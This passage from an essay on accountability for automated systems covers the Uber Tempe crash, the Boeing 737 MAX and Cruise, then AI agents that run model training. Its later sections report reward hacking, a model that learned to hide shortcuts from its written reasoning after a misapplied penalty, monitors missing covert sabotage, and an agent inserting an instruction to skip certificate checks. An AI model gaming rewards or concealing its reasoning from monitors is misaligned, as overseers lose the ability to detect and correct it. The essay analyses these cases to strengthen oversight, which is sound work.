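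Uber's engineers had programmed a one-second delay for such emergencies because they worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. During that second the software suppressed braking while it checked the hazard, and it did not alert the operator. After the delay it could brake up to its limit only if that would prevent the collision, not merely to reduce its severity. With 0.2 seconds left, it sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown. Vasquez turned the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

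Uber also switched off the Volvo's own automatic emergency braking whenever Uber's software was driving, partly because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements. Its braking system avoided hitting her in 17 of them and slowed the car to less than 10 mph in the other three, although the simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly.

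About five months before the crash, Uber had stopped putting a second operator in each car. The second operator had mainly taken notes on a laptop, which Uber replaced with a tablet that one person could use. Uber told investigators that the change allowed it to run more test cars. The NTSB concluded that the change also removed someone who might have noticed a hazard or reminded the driver to watch the road.

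Each car had a camera facing the operator, but managers seldom checked the footage unless someone reported a problem. Their checks between April 2017 and February 2018 found 18 operators breaking the ban on phone use, and managers dismissed nine of them. The NTSB found no evidence that anyone had reviewed Vasquez's footage before the crash. She had completed the route 73 times in autonomous mode and received a performance award for the last quarter of 2017.

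On the night of the crash, Vasquez was looking down for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads. Her phone account was streaming a television show throughout the trip. She looked down about six seconds before impact and looked up with about one second left. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react, which would probably have been enough to avoid Herzberg or reduce the force of the impact. It named Vasquez's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. The contributing factors it listed were Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and lack of measures against complacency, along with Herzberg's crossing away from a crosswalk and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

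The local prosecutors had worked with Uber before, so they passed the case to another county. Its chief prosecutor, Polk (2019), replied in a letter that there was "no basis for criminal liability" for the company, but did not explain why. Prosecutors charged Vasquez, the backup driver, with negligent homicide in 2020. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. According to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023), her lawyer argued that Uber should share the blame because a crash was inevitable with only one employee in the car. The prosecutor replied that Vasquez's only job was to watch the road.

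Uber settled with Herzberg's husband and daughter ten days after her death, and their lawyer gave few details (WLRN, 2018). Uber changed the software to keep an object's past positions after reclassifying it, removed the one-second delay and put a second operator back in the car. In Uber's own simulation of the crash, the revised software braked more than four seconds before the original time of impact and avoided the collision.

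### The Boeing 737 MAX

Pilots of the 737 MAX had to deal with a controller that their manuals did not describe. Boeing had fitted the aircraft with larger engines than earlier 737s and mounted them further forward, which made the nose tend to rise too far in some manoeuvres. To counter this, Boeing added software called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System), which tilted the horizontal tail to push the nose down.

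MCAS relied on the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. The aircraft had a sensor for this on each side of the nose, but MCAS used only one on each flight. On Lion Air Flight 610, in October 2018, that sensor read about 21 degrees too high. MCAS pushed the nose down, the pilots brought it up, and a few seconds later MCAS pushed it down again. After more than twenty of these cycles, the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board.

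In March 2019, a sensor on Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 failed shortly after take-off. The crew cut the electric power to the tail controls, as Boeing had instructed pilots to do after the first crash, but the aircraft was flying so fast that they could not move the tail by hand. When they restored power, MCAS pushed the nose down again. All 157 people on board died. As with the Mars Polar Lander, the software followed its specification but acted on false information about its surroundings.

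Boeing had made MCAS more powerful late in development. The original version operated only at high speed, needed a second kind of sensor reading to activate, and could move the tail by up to 0.6 degrees. In 2016 engineers extended it to low speeds, removed the need for the second reading, and let it move the tail by up to 2.5 degrees each time. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) staff who decided what training pilots needed still had the original version in mind. At Boeing's request, they had agreed to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manuals.

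Boeing had a commercial reason to keep training short, because it had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if pilots needed simulator sessions. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) write in *Unsafe at any AUC* that business pressure led Boeing to suppress many safety activities, and that the company offered regulators the system's record on a military tanker as sufficient evidence. But the 737 MAX version differed in important ways, and Boeing did not tell pilots about the differences. For instance, the tanker's version used two sensors.

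Divided knowledge also made it hard to hold an individual responsible. Prosecutors charged only Mark Forkner, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737 MAX, who dealt with the FAA on training. In November 2016 he found in a simulator that MCAS operated at low speed, and he told a colleague that he had "unknowingly" misled the regulators. Prosecutors alleged that he then concealed the change from the FAA. His lawyers argued that Boeing's engineers had not kept him informed and that the government was making him a scapegoat. A jury acquitted him in March 2022.

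Boeing's board dismissed its chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, in December 2019, and he left with stock and pension benefits worth about $62 million. In 2022 he paid $1 million to settle a regulator's claim that he had misled investors, without admitting or denying it.

Boeing's own criminal case lasted more than five years. In January 2021 the Justice Department charged the company with conspiring to defraud the United States by deceiving the FAA, but agreed to defer prosecution. Boeing agreed to pay $2.5 billion, including about $244 million as a criminal penalty, with most of the rest going to airlines as compensation. The department decided in May 2024 that Boeing had failed to meet its compliance obligations, ch-aviation recounts. Boeing then agreed to plead guilty, but a judge rejected the deal. In May 2025 the two sides reached a new agreement that let Boeing avoid prosecution if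 it paid or invested more than $1.1 billion. That total included another $445 million for the victims' families, Fortune (2025) reported at the time. Boeing could also choose its own compliance consultant instead of having an independent monitor, according to a later article in Fortune (2025).

Judge Reed O'Connor dismissed the charge in November 2025. According to FlightGlobal, he agreed with the families' lawyers that the deal "fails to secure the necessary accountability" for public safety, but concluded that he could not reject it on that ground. The Fifth Circuit rejected the families' challenge on 31 March 2026 (Fifth Circuit, 2026). In May it refused to rehear their appeals because it had no jurisdiction to review the dismissal (Curley, 2026, *5th Circ. Won't Rehear DOJ's Dropped Boeing Criminal Case*). Some families are still asking juries for damages. Boeing has paid large sums and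 given investigators many documents, but no court has decided which of its people were to blame for the design of MCAS.

### Cruise in San Francisco

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman who was crossing the street and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The human driver fled. The taxi braked hard but hit her, then stopped. Its software misclassified the collision as a side impact, so the taxi pulled over as programmed, dragging her about 20 feet before stopping again. She survived with serious injuries.

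Cruise's engineers had chosen that response in advance. Moving out of traffic makes sense after a minor collision, because a stopped car may cause another accident. In this case the software's estimate of the woman's position was no longer accurate, and the car had no driver to look underneath it. Cruise recalled 950 vehicles the following month to change how they behaved after a collision.

More than 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging before the company met California's Department of Motor Vehicles the next day, according to a review by Quinn Emanuel, a law firm that Cruise hired. Cruise's representatives intended to show officials the full video and let them draw their own conclusions. They did not mention the dragging, even when connection problems interrupted the video in some meetings with regulators. They also left it out of their account to journalists. The lawyers found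 poor leadership and an adversarial attitude towards regulators, but did not find that staff intended to deceive them.

The department suspended Cruise's permits on 24 October, citing the danger to the public and the company's misrepresentation of safety information. Cruise's chief executive, Kyle Vogt, resigned in November, and the company dismissed nine executives in December. California's utilities regulator fined Cruise $112,500, and the federal road safety regulator fined it $1.5 million for incomplete crash reports. In November 2024 Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report, and paid a $500,000 criminal fine under a deferred prosecution agreement. General Motors stopped funding the taxi service the next month.

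Under Bovens's definition, Cruise owed regulators an explanation, and it failed to give a complete one. This failure was separate from the misclassified collision, because engineers could have fixed the software fault without the company telling officials anything more. The incomplete account also delayed scrutiny of cars that were still on the road.

In the federal criminal cases against Boeing and Cruise, prosecutors charged the companies over what they told regulators, not for building an unsafe controller. Perhaps this is because it is much easier to prove that a statement was false than to show who was at fault for a design that hundreds of people worked on. As a result, a company that discloses a dangerous design may face less criminal risk than one that hides a fault.

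### Moral crumple zones and liability sinks

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish introduced the term "moral crumple zone" for cases in which people blame a human operator who had limited control over an automated system. Elish argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) that the operator absorbs the blame and so protects the technology's reputation, as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A control panel light went out when the system sent a valve the command to close, whether or not the valve had closed. Early accounts emphasised the mistakes of operators who had relied on the light.

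The 737 MAX pilots fit this description. Boeing had not told them about MCAS before the first crash, yet some early commentary focused on their skills. After the second crash, Muilenburg suggested that they had not completely followed Boeing's procedures.

The Tempe case is harder to classify. Vasquez had a clear view and could steer and brake, and the NTSB found that an attentive driver would probably have had time to do so. She was at fault under almost any ordinary standard. But prosecutors charged only her, although the NTSB traced part of the risk to Uber's decisions about braking, staffing and supervision. The idea of a moral crumple zone fits how blame was distributed in Tempe better than it fits Vasquez's own conduct. Elish's argument requires only that the operator's share of blame be out of proportion to their control, so it can apply even when the operator is at fault.

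Tom Lawton, an intensive care doctor, and colleagues describe a similar problem in *Clinicians risk becoming 'liability sinks' for artificial intelligence* (2024). When an AI system recommends a treatment and a clinician accepts or rejects it, the clinician may do little more than check that the recommendation seems sensible, but remains legally accountable for the decision. Lawton and colleagues argue that clinicians could therefore absorb liability for recommendations they did not properly understand or control, and could also suffer the guilt that often follows harm to a patient. They want developers to consider other designs that give clinicians more room to weigh a patient's preferences.

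A moral crumple zone mainly concerns blame, while a liability sink concerns legal exposure. The two can affect different parties in the same accident. For example, Vasquez was criminally convicted, but Uber settled with Herzberg's family.

Nobody was supervising the Cruise taxi from the driver's seat, and the company and its executives faced the consequences. One case is not enough to show that removing the operator shifts responsibility to the company and its leadership. Regulators might have treated Cruise much more leniently if it had described the whole collision at the first meeting.

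### Ironies of automation

Uber relied on its operators to do what its software did badly. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge had described this pattern in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about industrial plants and aircraft. She wrote that designers often automate a task because they consider people unreliable, but leave people to do whatever the designers cannot automate. They also expect a person to monitor a machine installed because it does the job better.

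Bainbridge gave several reasons why such a person is likely to intervene late or badly:

- Even a motivated person cannot watch effectively for rare events for more than about half an hour.
- Manual skills decline without practice, although an operator who takes over in an emergency may need more skill than usual.
- Someone who has been controlling a process knows its current state, whereas someone who has only been monitoring it may need time to work out what is happening.

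More reliable automation can make monitoring worse. The NTSB cites research showing that people are less likely to detect failures in a system that seldom fails. After 73 uneventful trips around the same route, an operator has little reason to expect trouble on the next one. That does not excuse Vasquez for streaming a television show, and half an hour of boredom cannot explain her inattention, because she was already looking down before the car reached the public road. But the NTSB called her prolonged distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, which is poor monitoring by people who trust an automated system. The company could have predicted this distraction and had cameras that could detect it.

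Boeing's safety analysis depended on pilots responding to an unwanted MCAS command within about four seconds. In 2012, one of Boeing's test pilots took more than ten seconds in a simulator and considered the result catastrophic. The pilots on the two flights also had to interpret several misleading warnings at once.

In *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*, George, Suryana and colleagues (2026) used a simulator to examine how drivers feel when they have to correct automation. Each of 24 drivers completed eight trials overtaking traffic on a two-way road, and in every trial the automated steering turned towards a motorcycle without warning. In four trials the driver and the automation steered together, while in the other four the driver took over by turning the wheel firmly enough. The more the driver and the automation pulled the wheel in different directions,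 the less the driver felt that the car understood their intentions. Drivers also reported less meaningful control when the system resisted their steering.

The drivers knew the system might fail, and each trial lasted less than two minutes, so the experiment did not test how people monitor a car for hours. George and colleagues treat their results as preliminary because all the drivers came from one university community and were aged 23 to 36. They also cite earlier research in which people's sense of causing an action weakened as automation increased. People who feel they did not cause an action are less willing to accept responsibility for it, so an operator may sincerely reject blame that others consider obvious.

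### Experiments on blame

The public tends to blame the human when a person and a machine share control. In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (2020), Awad and colleagues described fatal crashes to participants. Each car had a primary driver and a secondary driver who could intervene, and either could be a human or a machine. When only one driver made an error, participants blamed that driver more, whether human or machine. When a human and a machine both made errors, as in the Tempe crash, participants reduced the machine's share of the blame. Awad and colleagues warned that juries might respond too weakly to faults in automated cars, and suggested that lawmakers should set the standards instead.

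Beckers and colleagues found in *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes that they cannot reasonably avoid* (2022) that participants blamed the driver most, even though they recognised that automation had reduced the driver's ability to avoid the crash. People may therefore not blame drivers simply because they underestimate how difficult it is to take over from automation, and explaining Bainbridge's argument to a jury might have less effect than a defence lawyer would hope.

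Emergency workers seem to apply a similar standard to themselves. In *Acceptance and Responsibility Attribution Toward Autonomous Ambulances Across Driving Conditions*, Yamazoe and Yamaguchi (2026) surveyed 34 staff at a fire station in Himeji, Japan, about a hypothetical self-driving ambulance whose crew would not need to use the steering wheel or pedals. Participants chose who would be most responsible for a crash, first on an ordinary journey and then on an emergency run.

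| Party considered most responsible | Ordinary journey | Emergency run |
|---|---|---|
| Onboard crew | 21 (61.8%) | 19 (55.9%) |
| Driving system or its manufacturer | 8 (23.5%) | 9 (26.5%) |
| Fire department | 5 (14.7%) | 6 (17.6%) |

Eighteen participants chose the crew both times, and on average assigned it about 85% of the responsibility. These judgements hardly changed between the two situations, but participants were more anxious about emergency runs (a standardised difference of 0.63, usually considered medium-sized) and thought automation would improve safety less on them (0.55).

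The sample is small and comes from a single station. Yamazoe and Yamaguchi always asked about the ordinary journey first, which may have encouraged participants to repeat their answers. They did not run a statistical test on the choice of responsible party. The result is surprising because the crew might have been caring for a patient when the crash happened. It may reflect a professional duty to look after everyone on board more than a belief that the crew could have prevented the crash. One participant refused to use automated driving if the driver could be held responsible for what it did.

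Other studies had different results. Yamazoe and Yamaguchi cite one in which people attributed less responsibility to humans as automation increased, partly because they thought the humans had less control. In another, participants held carmakers and the government more responsible when the car at fault was driving itself than when a person was driving it. The evidence for a bias against operators is therefore strongest where a person was supposed to supervise the machine and also made a mistake.

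All these experiments measure opinions about invented accidents, where the researchers decide what happened. In real accidents, investigators have to establish what happened, and their findings may help or harm the operator. In Tempe, police released dashcam video in which Herzberg emerges from darkness about two seconds before impact, and a viewer could easily conclude that no driver would have seen her in time. Polk warned in the letter that the video probably did not show the scene accurately, and asked for an expert analysis of what the person in the driver's seat would have seen. The video had made Vasquez look less culpable than she was, because when police returned to the road at night with the same car, the officer driving it could see a colleague in dark clothing from 637 feet away.

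The NTSB's finding of probable cause does not assign blame either. By regulation, its investigations do not determine anyone's rights or liabilities, and federal law bars its reports as evidence in civil claims for damages. The agency can establish that an attentive driver would probably have avoided Herzberg, and that Uber's managers seldom checked whether their drivers were attentive. How much blame the driver and the managers each deserve is a moral and legal judgement. In this case, only prosecutors and a judge who accepted a plea made that judgement formally, and no jury heard the evidence about Uber.

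## What happens to accountability when automation trains the controller?

Uber's engineers could explain their test car's one-second braking delay because they had chosen it. If the car had learned to delay braking in training, because the delay scored well in simulated traffic, no engineer would have had a reason to give. Investigators would have had to ask who chose the simulated traffic and the scoring, and might have found that another program chose both. Matthias worried about machines that keep learning in use, but a program that controls training can create a similar problem in a machine that never changes after installation.

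### Training as a control loop

In training, the process that updates the model is its controller. In reinforcement learning, for example, the model attempts a task many times, a grader scores each attempt, and an algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Each adjustment is a control action, and the feedback is the grader's rewards and the results of periodic tests. The owners may care most about a reactor staying cool when two sensors disagree, but that concern affects training only if somebody has built it into a reward or a test.

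The feedback is also slow. A valve program gets new temperature readings constantly, whereas a training process may wait hours for a useful score. *Athanor* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) defines the delay as the time it takes to train a model and evaluate the result. It also describes the scores as noisy, because a limited test may rank two similar models in the wrong order, and incomplete, because each test covers only part of an ability.

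Harm comes later than any of these scores, and at the resin plant it came nine days after the release. The accident revealed at the plant what the tests had missed, but the people able to correct the tests may have worked for the supplier. The operating log is also at the plant, while whoever runs the pipeline holds the training record.

An error can also outlast the round of training that introduced it. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Roesner and Kohno in which one AI agent rewrote another. Some benchmark tasks used self-signed security certificates, so the rewriting agent added a standing instruction to skip certificate checks. Later versions inherited the instruction and wrote insecure code on ordinary tasks, even after further rounds on a clean benchmark. An investigator who examined only those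 later rounds would have found nothing wrong with the benchmark.

According to *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (2026), organisations need to be able to assign responsibility even when a system set its own configuration, and to audit a configuration that no longer exists. They therefore have to keep records of earlier versions. A pipeline that overwrites the old version with each release makes such an audit nearly impossible.

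### Which decisions agents take

AI agents can now run much of this loop. In *AutoRL*, Tang, Shi and colleagues (2026) built a group of agents that supervises reinforcement learning as it runs. Four of them watch for numerical faults, odd behaviour, falling test scores and stalled progress. When one reports a problem, three others diagnose it separately, criticise each other's proposals and vote on a recommendation. A coordinating agent then decides whether to leave the run alone, change settings while training continues, or stop the run, alter the code or data, and resume from a saved copy of the model.

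In one experiment, the agents kept a coding model training for 14.7 days and repaired 11 failures. The share of software engineering tasks that the model solved on the first attempt rose from 52.29% to 65.13%. In another experiment, the agents started with 131 proposals and carried out 20 plans, all of which refined the existing method. They adopted none of the three proposals that would have redesigned the learning rule.

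Zhou and colleagues gave four agents, all running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, the wider task of turning a small raw language model into a general assistant without human research advice. In 104 hours, and for about $12,000, the agents raised the model's average score on six tests from 15.9 to 67.3. Its score on a second set of tests, which the agents did not know existed, rose from 9.2 to 48.2. The model vendor's finished version scored 66.5 on the first set and 47.9 on the second.

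| Decision | AutoRL | Athanor |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | Researchers | Operator |
| How to measure success | Researchers, before the run | Operator, before the run |
| Training data | Agents select it; researchers control access to additional sources | Agents, who may add public datasets once the system has removed test material |
| Rewards and training code | Agents, within a permitted scope | Agents |
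| Approval of each change | Coordinating agent | None required |
| Budget or duration | Researchers | Operator |

In both systems, people control the goal and the measurement, and agents make most of the decisions in between. But this division is not firm, because Athanor's operator can be "a person or an agent acting for one".

Earlier versions of Athanor required a form for each recipe and an approval for each experiment. Zhou and colleagues dropped these requirements because they constrained stronger agents more than they helped. That seems reasonable for research on a small model, where a bad experiment wastes money. But a person who approves an experiment can also accept a duty to explain the decision. An engineer who removed the approval step from a plant's training pipeline to save time would also remove that duty.

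Both systems keep unusually thorough records. AutoRL's agents log each change with its intended effect and the saved version it started from, and they preserve dissenting views. Athanor stores every request, result and transcript. The resin plant's manager could have learned from records like these what the pipeline did, but not who was responsible for reading them.

In September 2026 Anthropic, in a post on measuring the pace of AI development, estimated that Claude had led 26% of the company's research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic based the estimate on ratings from its own models. According to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026), an AI "leads" when it completes most of a task from a high-level request while a human supervises, corrects its course and approves the output. The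 paper points out that a human can do all this without understanding the output. The 26% figure covers research and development in general, so it does not establish how much of its own training Claude directed.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) reports a more modest finding about Google's own work: automation is taking over some components of AI research and development, but humans remain involved. People can be involved in work, or approve it, with very different levels of understanding.

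### When the trainer and the checker make the same mistakes

Athanor's results give companies some reason to be cautious about using a second AI system to check the first. The four agents caught problems with the format, length and difficulty of their training data but rarely checked whether its answers were correct. They were copies of one model, and within an hour all four were building on the same public dataset. A fifth copy reviewing their work might well have neglected to check the answers too.

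Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, expresses this concern mathematically. For each situation, let *b* be the probability that the builder introduces a flaw and *t* the probability that the checker misses it. If the two act independently within each situation, the overall probability that a flaw gets through is

P(escape) = E[*b*] × E[*t*] + Cov(*b*, *t*)

where E is the average over all situations and Cov, the covariance, measures how far the two probabilities rise and fall together. Suppose both average 10%. If they are unrelated, flaws escape in 1% of situations. Now suppose that one situation in ten is hard, and that builder and checker each fail 90% of the time there and about 1% of the time elsewhere. Both averages are still 10%, but flaws now escape in about 8% of situations.

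Before language models existed, John Knight and Nancy Leveson found that 27 programs written independently to the same specification often failed on the same inputs. Ghanem argues that shared training data makes this problem worse, because a model that tends to produce a flaw also tends to classify it as normal. Using a different supplier may not help if both suppliers trained on the same public code. Ghanem acknowledges that nobody has measured the effect across building, defending and testing together. The argument also concerns software security, not vehicles or plants.

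After an accident, an organisation could point to two favourable reviews that, if Ghanem is right, amount to little more than one opinion. The organisation would have followed a procedure that looked sensible, and the people who relied on the reviews could say so in their defence. Ghanem proposes that organisations measure a reviewer's independence by checking whether the reviewer misses the builder's flaws more often than flaws from elsewhere. Formal proofs and conventional testing tools can restore some independence for the kinds of fault they cover. Under Ghanem's proposal, people would still decide what the specification should require and halt the system as a last resort. They would also keep accountability, which current governance instruments do not let anyone delegate to a machine.

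### Google's misapplied penalty

A training error can also damage the evidence people would use to find it. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives Google's account of such a case. Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read this text for signs of problems such as reward hacking, in which a model earns its reward through a shortcut, for example by making a test pass without fixing the program. In one training run, Google accidentally applied its penalty for shortcuts to the model's written reasoning, so the model could lose reward for what it wrote about a shortcut.

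*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes figures from Google's safety report. They come from a small run that was not part of any production model. Over the course of training, open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61%, as measured by the frequency of hacking-related terms, while the features of solutions that Google associates with reward hacking became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end.

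If the 26% increase reflects an equal increase in shortcuts, every 1,000 shortcuts at the start would have become 1,260 by the end. By a rough calculation, a reviewer reading the reasoning could have found 888 of the first 1,000 but only about 800 of the 1,260. The reviewer would have reported a fall of about a tenth while the true number rose by about a quarter. Someone who only counted suspicious words would have seen a much larger apparent fall.

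Google compared this with a similar run in which it hid the model's thoughts. Mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant in that run, which is good evidence that pressure on the reasoning caused the silence in the first. The evidence that the pressure also caused the extra shortcuts is weaker, since a model may take more of them anyway as it learns what earns reward.

Pu and colleagues cite work by Baker and colleagues in which penalising suspicious reasoning hid the evidence of unwanted actions without eliminating them. Google's response is to avoid penalising what models write in their reasoning. That may not be quite enough, because Pu and colleagues also report that training on outputs alone can alter the reasoning, since the same weights produce both.

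Written reasoning was never a complete record. More than a tenth of the shortcuts in Google's run went unmentioned in it from the start, and models sometimes write plausible justifications for incompatible answers. But in tests of covert sabotage that Pu and colleagues describe, monitors detected more attacks when they could read the agents' reasoning, although they still missed some.

Without this evidence, the developers may be unable to explain why a model behaved as it did, even if they sincerely want to. The people who approve the model may also have an honest excuse, because the reasoning they read contained few warnings. The inquiry then has to turn to whoever configured the penalty, who may have left or may work for another company. Nothing alerts the investigators to look there, because the log is complete and only its relation to the model's conduct has changed. Google could detect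 the change because it had measured the solutions separately from the reasoning.

### Tracing a failure through training

Pu and colleagues separate technical contribution, operational responsibility and governance accountability, each of which needs its own evidence. The resin plant illustrates the differences.

| What investigators want to establish | Question | Evidence | At the resin plant |
|---|---|---|---|
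| Technical contribution | Which changes affected the outcome? | Tests that remove one component at a time; tests of how changes interact | Retraining the valve program on data that includes disagreeing sensors |
| Operational responsibility | Which duties applied, and did people fulfil them? | Assigned roles, the information available at the time, attempts at recovery | Job descriptions, the supplier's contract, access to test results |
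| Governance accountability | Who must explain what happened and put it right? | Records of authorisation, delegation and review | The approval record, which lists only a software account |

Technical contribution resembles causal responsibility in the York group's scheme, but it can be harder to establish when a system has passed through many versions. Two changes that are harmless alone may be dangerous together. At the resin plant, the poor choice of data might not have mattered if the tests had included sensors that disagreed. Investigators who remove only one change at a time could therefore miss an interaction. Each additional experiment may require another training run, and investigators need the saved versions to start from.

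A good answer to one question can be mistaken for an answer to the others. Google's comparison run helps establish what the penalty did to the model, but it can't show whose duty it was to check where the penalty applied. A log might record which agent changed a reward and what evidence it used, but that doesn't give anyone the duty to answer for the change. Somebody has to assign that duty, and published safety frameworks already leave some duties without a named owner.

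### AI laboratories and safety-critical products

AutoRL, Athanor, Google's run and Anthropic's estimate all concern the development of language models. None involved training a controller for a car, aircraft, hospital device or chemical plant, and none measured physical harm. They show that agents can make many training decisions and that a training error can hide evidence, but not how often either happens in safety-critical industries.

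The structure of the loop carries over. Any pipeline that trains a controller relies on rewards and tests that stand in for safe operation, and the controller may meet a situation the tests left out. Google's error carries over less directly, because a valve program does not write out its reasoning. A plant could still make a comparable mistake by penalising the program for nuisance alarms during training. The program might then learn to raise fewer alarms in dangerous conditions too, and the alarm record would look better as the plant became less safe.

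The two cases differ more sharply in how they recover from failure. AutoRL's coordinating agent can return to a saved copy of the model, losing some computing time. For physical systems, *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) treats restoring the software and containing its external consequences as separate requirements. The resin company could reinstall the previous version of its program within minutes, but its vessel would still be buckled.

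### Comprehension audits

Bodkin and colleagues propose comprehension audits to check whether the people responsible for AI research still understand it. Auditors choose a piece of work, such as an experiment, a change to a training recipe or a new dataset, and question the people who directed it and accepted its results, much as in an oral thesis examination. Participants may use software to find and display their work, but they must analyse it and answer questions themselves.

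The participants must thoroughly understand the work's design, how its code behaves, and the process that produced it. They must also be reasonably familiar with the findings and their analysis. They do not have to explain why the trained model behaves as it does beyond what the industry generally understands. No single person has to know everything, but at least one of them must be able to answer questions about each important aspect. The auditors give short notice and look for evidence that this understanding existed when the team approved the work, so that people cannot pass just by studying for the meeting.

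Bodkin and colleagues want outside experts with long-term access to the laboratory to conduct the audits, though a company's internal auditors could also do so. A review board would supervise the auditors and hear appeals. If a team fails an audit, the company would have to pause the release of anything that depends on the team's work, including for internal use, until the team fixes the problem. Repeated failures would cost the unit its authority to release systems. As in a just culture, individuals would not be disciplined or given a poor performance review for failing.

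Auditors would need to examine only a sample of contributions. If a fraction *p* of all contributions would fail, a random sample of *n* audits finds at least one failure with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>, provided that failures are independent. A 99% chance of finding one takes 17 audits if the failure rate is 25%, and 90 if it is 5%. Random sampling is therefore much better at detecting a general loss of understanding than a rare but dangerous lapse, which auditors would have to find by looking for warning signs.

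To see whether human attention is declining, Bodkin and colleagues studied code changes in about 2,100 open-source AI repositories. Between early 2024 and mid-2026, regular contributors' code output rose by a median of 183%. Reviewers' comments per thousand lines fell to 36% of the original rate for changes that showed signs of AI use, and to 46% for other changes. The rates would fall by about this much if reviewers wrote roughly the same number of comments as before on nearly three times as much code. Comments are only a rough measure of attention, and open-source projects may differ from the leading laboratories. Bodkin and colleagues also quote OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam, who wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore".

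A comprehension audit might have caught Google's misapplied penalty. Participants must thoroughly understand how their code behaves, so an auditor could have asked which text the penalty applied to. But the auditors would have had to choose a small run outside any production model and think to ask this question.

No laboratory has piloted the audits, and Bodkin and colleagues describe their grading criteria as immature. Few outside organisations have the necessary expertise, and those that do mostly depend on laboratories' voluntary cooperation, which may discourage them from reporting failures. Commercial competition could also lead companies to weaken the standard over time. Even a strict audit would only partly solve Matthias's problem, because a team can pass without being able to explain or predict a particular action by the model it trained.

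The proposal is meant for the leading AI laboratories, which have the staff and money to support it. Bodkin and colleagues think extending it to other software is a promising subject for research. They note that nuclear operators and drug manufacturers already have to meet requirements for certified knowledge, though their systems rest on better-understood principles. The resin company would have trouble even identifying the people who directed a piece of work and accepted its results, which it must do before auditors can question them.

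## Do safety analyses count lost accountability as a loss?

Engineers begin a safety analysis by deciding which outcomes they want to prevent. Suppose the resin company's engineers had listed injuries, property damage and pollution a year before the accident. They would have had little reason to note that nobody approved new versions of the valve program, unless they could connect this to one of those three outcomes. Most of the main safety standards would have led them to a similar list. STPA, the hazard analysis based on STAMP, would have allowed them to add lost accountability, but analysts who apply it to AI have tended to list related losses instead, such as reputation and legal standing.

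### What the standards count as harm

IEC 61508 is the general international standard for safety functions that rely on electronics or software, and the basis of more specific standards for process plants. It defines harm as physical injury, damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment, so the buckled vessel would count as harm even though nobody was near it. ISO 26262 adapts the standard to road vehicles but counts only injury and damage to health as harm, which would exclude a driverless car wrecking itself in an empty field. Carmakers grade possible injuries from S0, for none, to S3, for fatal injuries and life-threatening ones that the victim may not survive.

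The US Department of Defense's system safety standard, *MIL-STD-882E*, covers hardware and software from design to disposal. It defines a mishap as an event that unintentionally causes death, injury, occupational illness, or damage to equipment, property or the environment. Analysts assign each mishap to the most severe of four categories whose threshold it meets for any type of loss.

| Severity | People | Environment | Monetary loss |
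|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Death or permanent total disability | Irreversible significant impact | $10 million or more |
| Critical | Permanent partial disability, or injury or illness that may put three or more people in hospital | Reversible significant impact | $1 million to under $10 million |
| Marginal | Injury or illness that costs at least one working day | Reversible moderate impact | $100,000 to under $1 million |
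| Negligible | Injury or illness that costs no working days | Minimal impact | Under $100,000 |

Monetary loss includes repairs, cleanup and the cost of injuries, plus "any known fines or penalties" that result from the mishap. Fines are the nearest thing to accountability in these categories. Cruise's three fines after the San Francisco collision came to about $2.1 million, which would rate as critical on this scale. An analyst could object, though, that the fines resulted from the company's incomplete reports and not from the collision. The scale would count the fines as a cost to Cruise, but it has no column for regulators' difficulty in finding out what happened.

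*Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) explains how to build a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Engineers list the decisions the system may face, compare the real state of the world with the system's model of it, and work out the outcome of each option. All the examples of severity in this part of the guidance are injuries or deaths. An office robot that fails to detect a person in its path and keeps going may bruise an adult or break a small child's bone. An insulin pump that cuts a patient's dose without medical need may kill the patient if no clinician notices.

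Hawkins and colleagues leave legal and ethical considerations to separate guidance and take the definition of "sufficiently safe" as an input, so whoever writes that definition could include accountability in it. Hawkins and colleagues do want developers to define how a human and an autonomous system divide responsibilities when they share a task. The narrow scope does not reflect a lack of interest in accountability at York, since Ibrahim Habli co-wrote both the guidance and *Mind the Gaps*, the paper that separated responsibility gaps from liability gaps.

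Unlike the engineering standards, the EU AI Act defines a "serious incident" to include breaches of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights. A welfare agency's unexplained refusal of benefits might qualify if it broke such an obligation. A chemical company's missing approval record would be harder to fit under any part of the definition.

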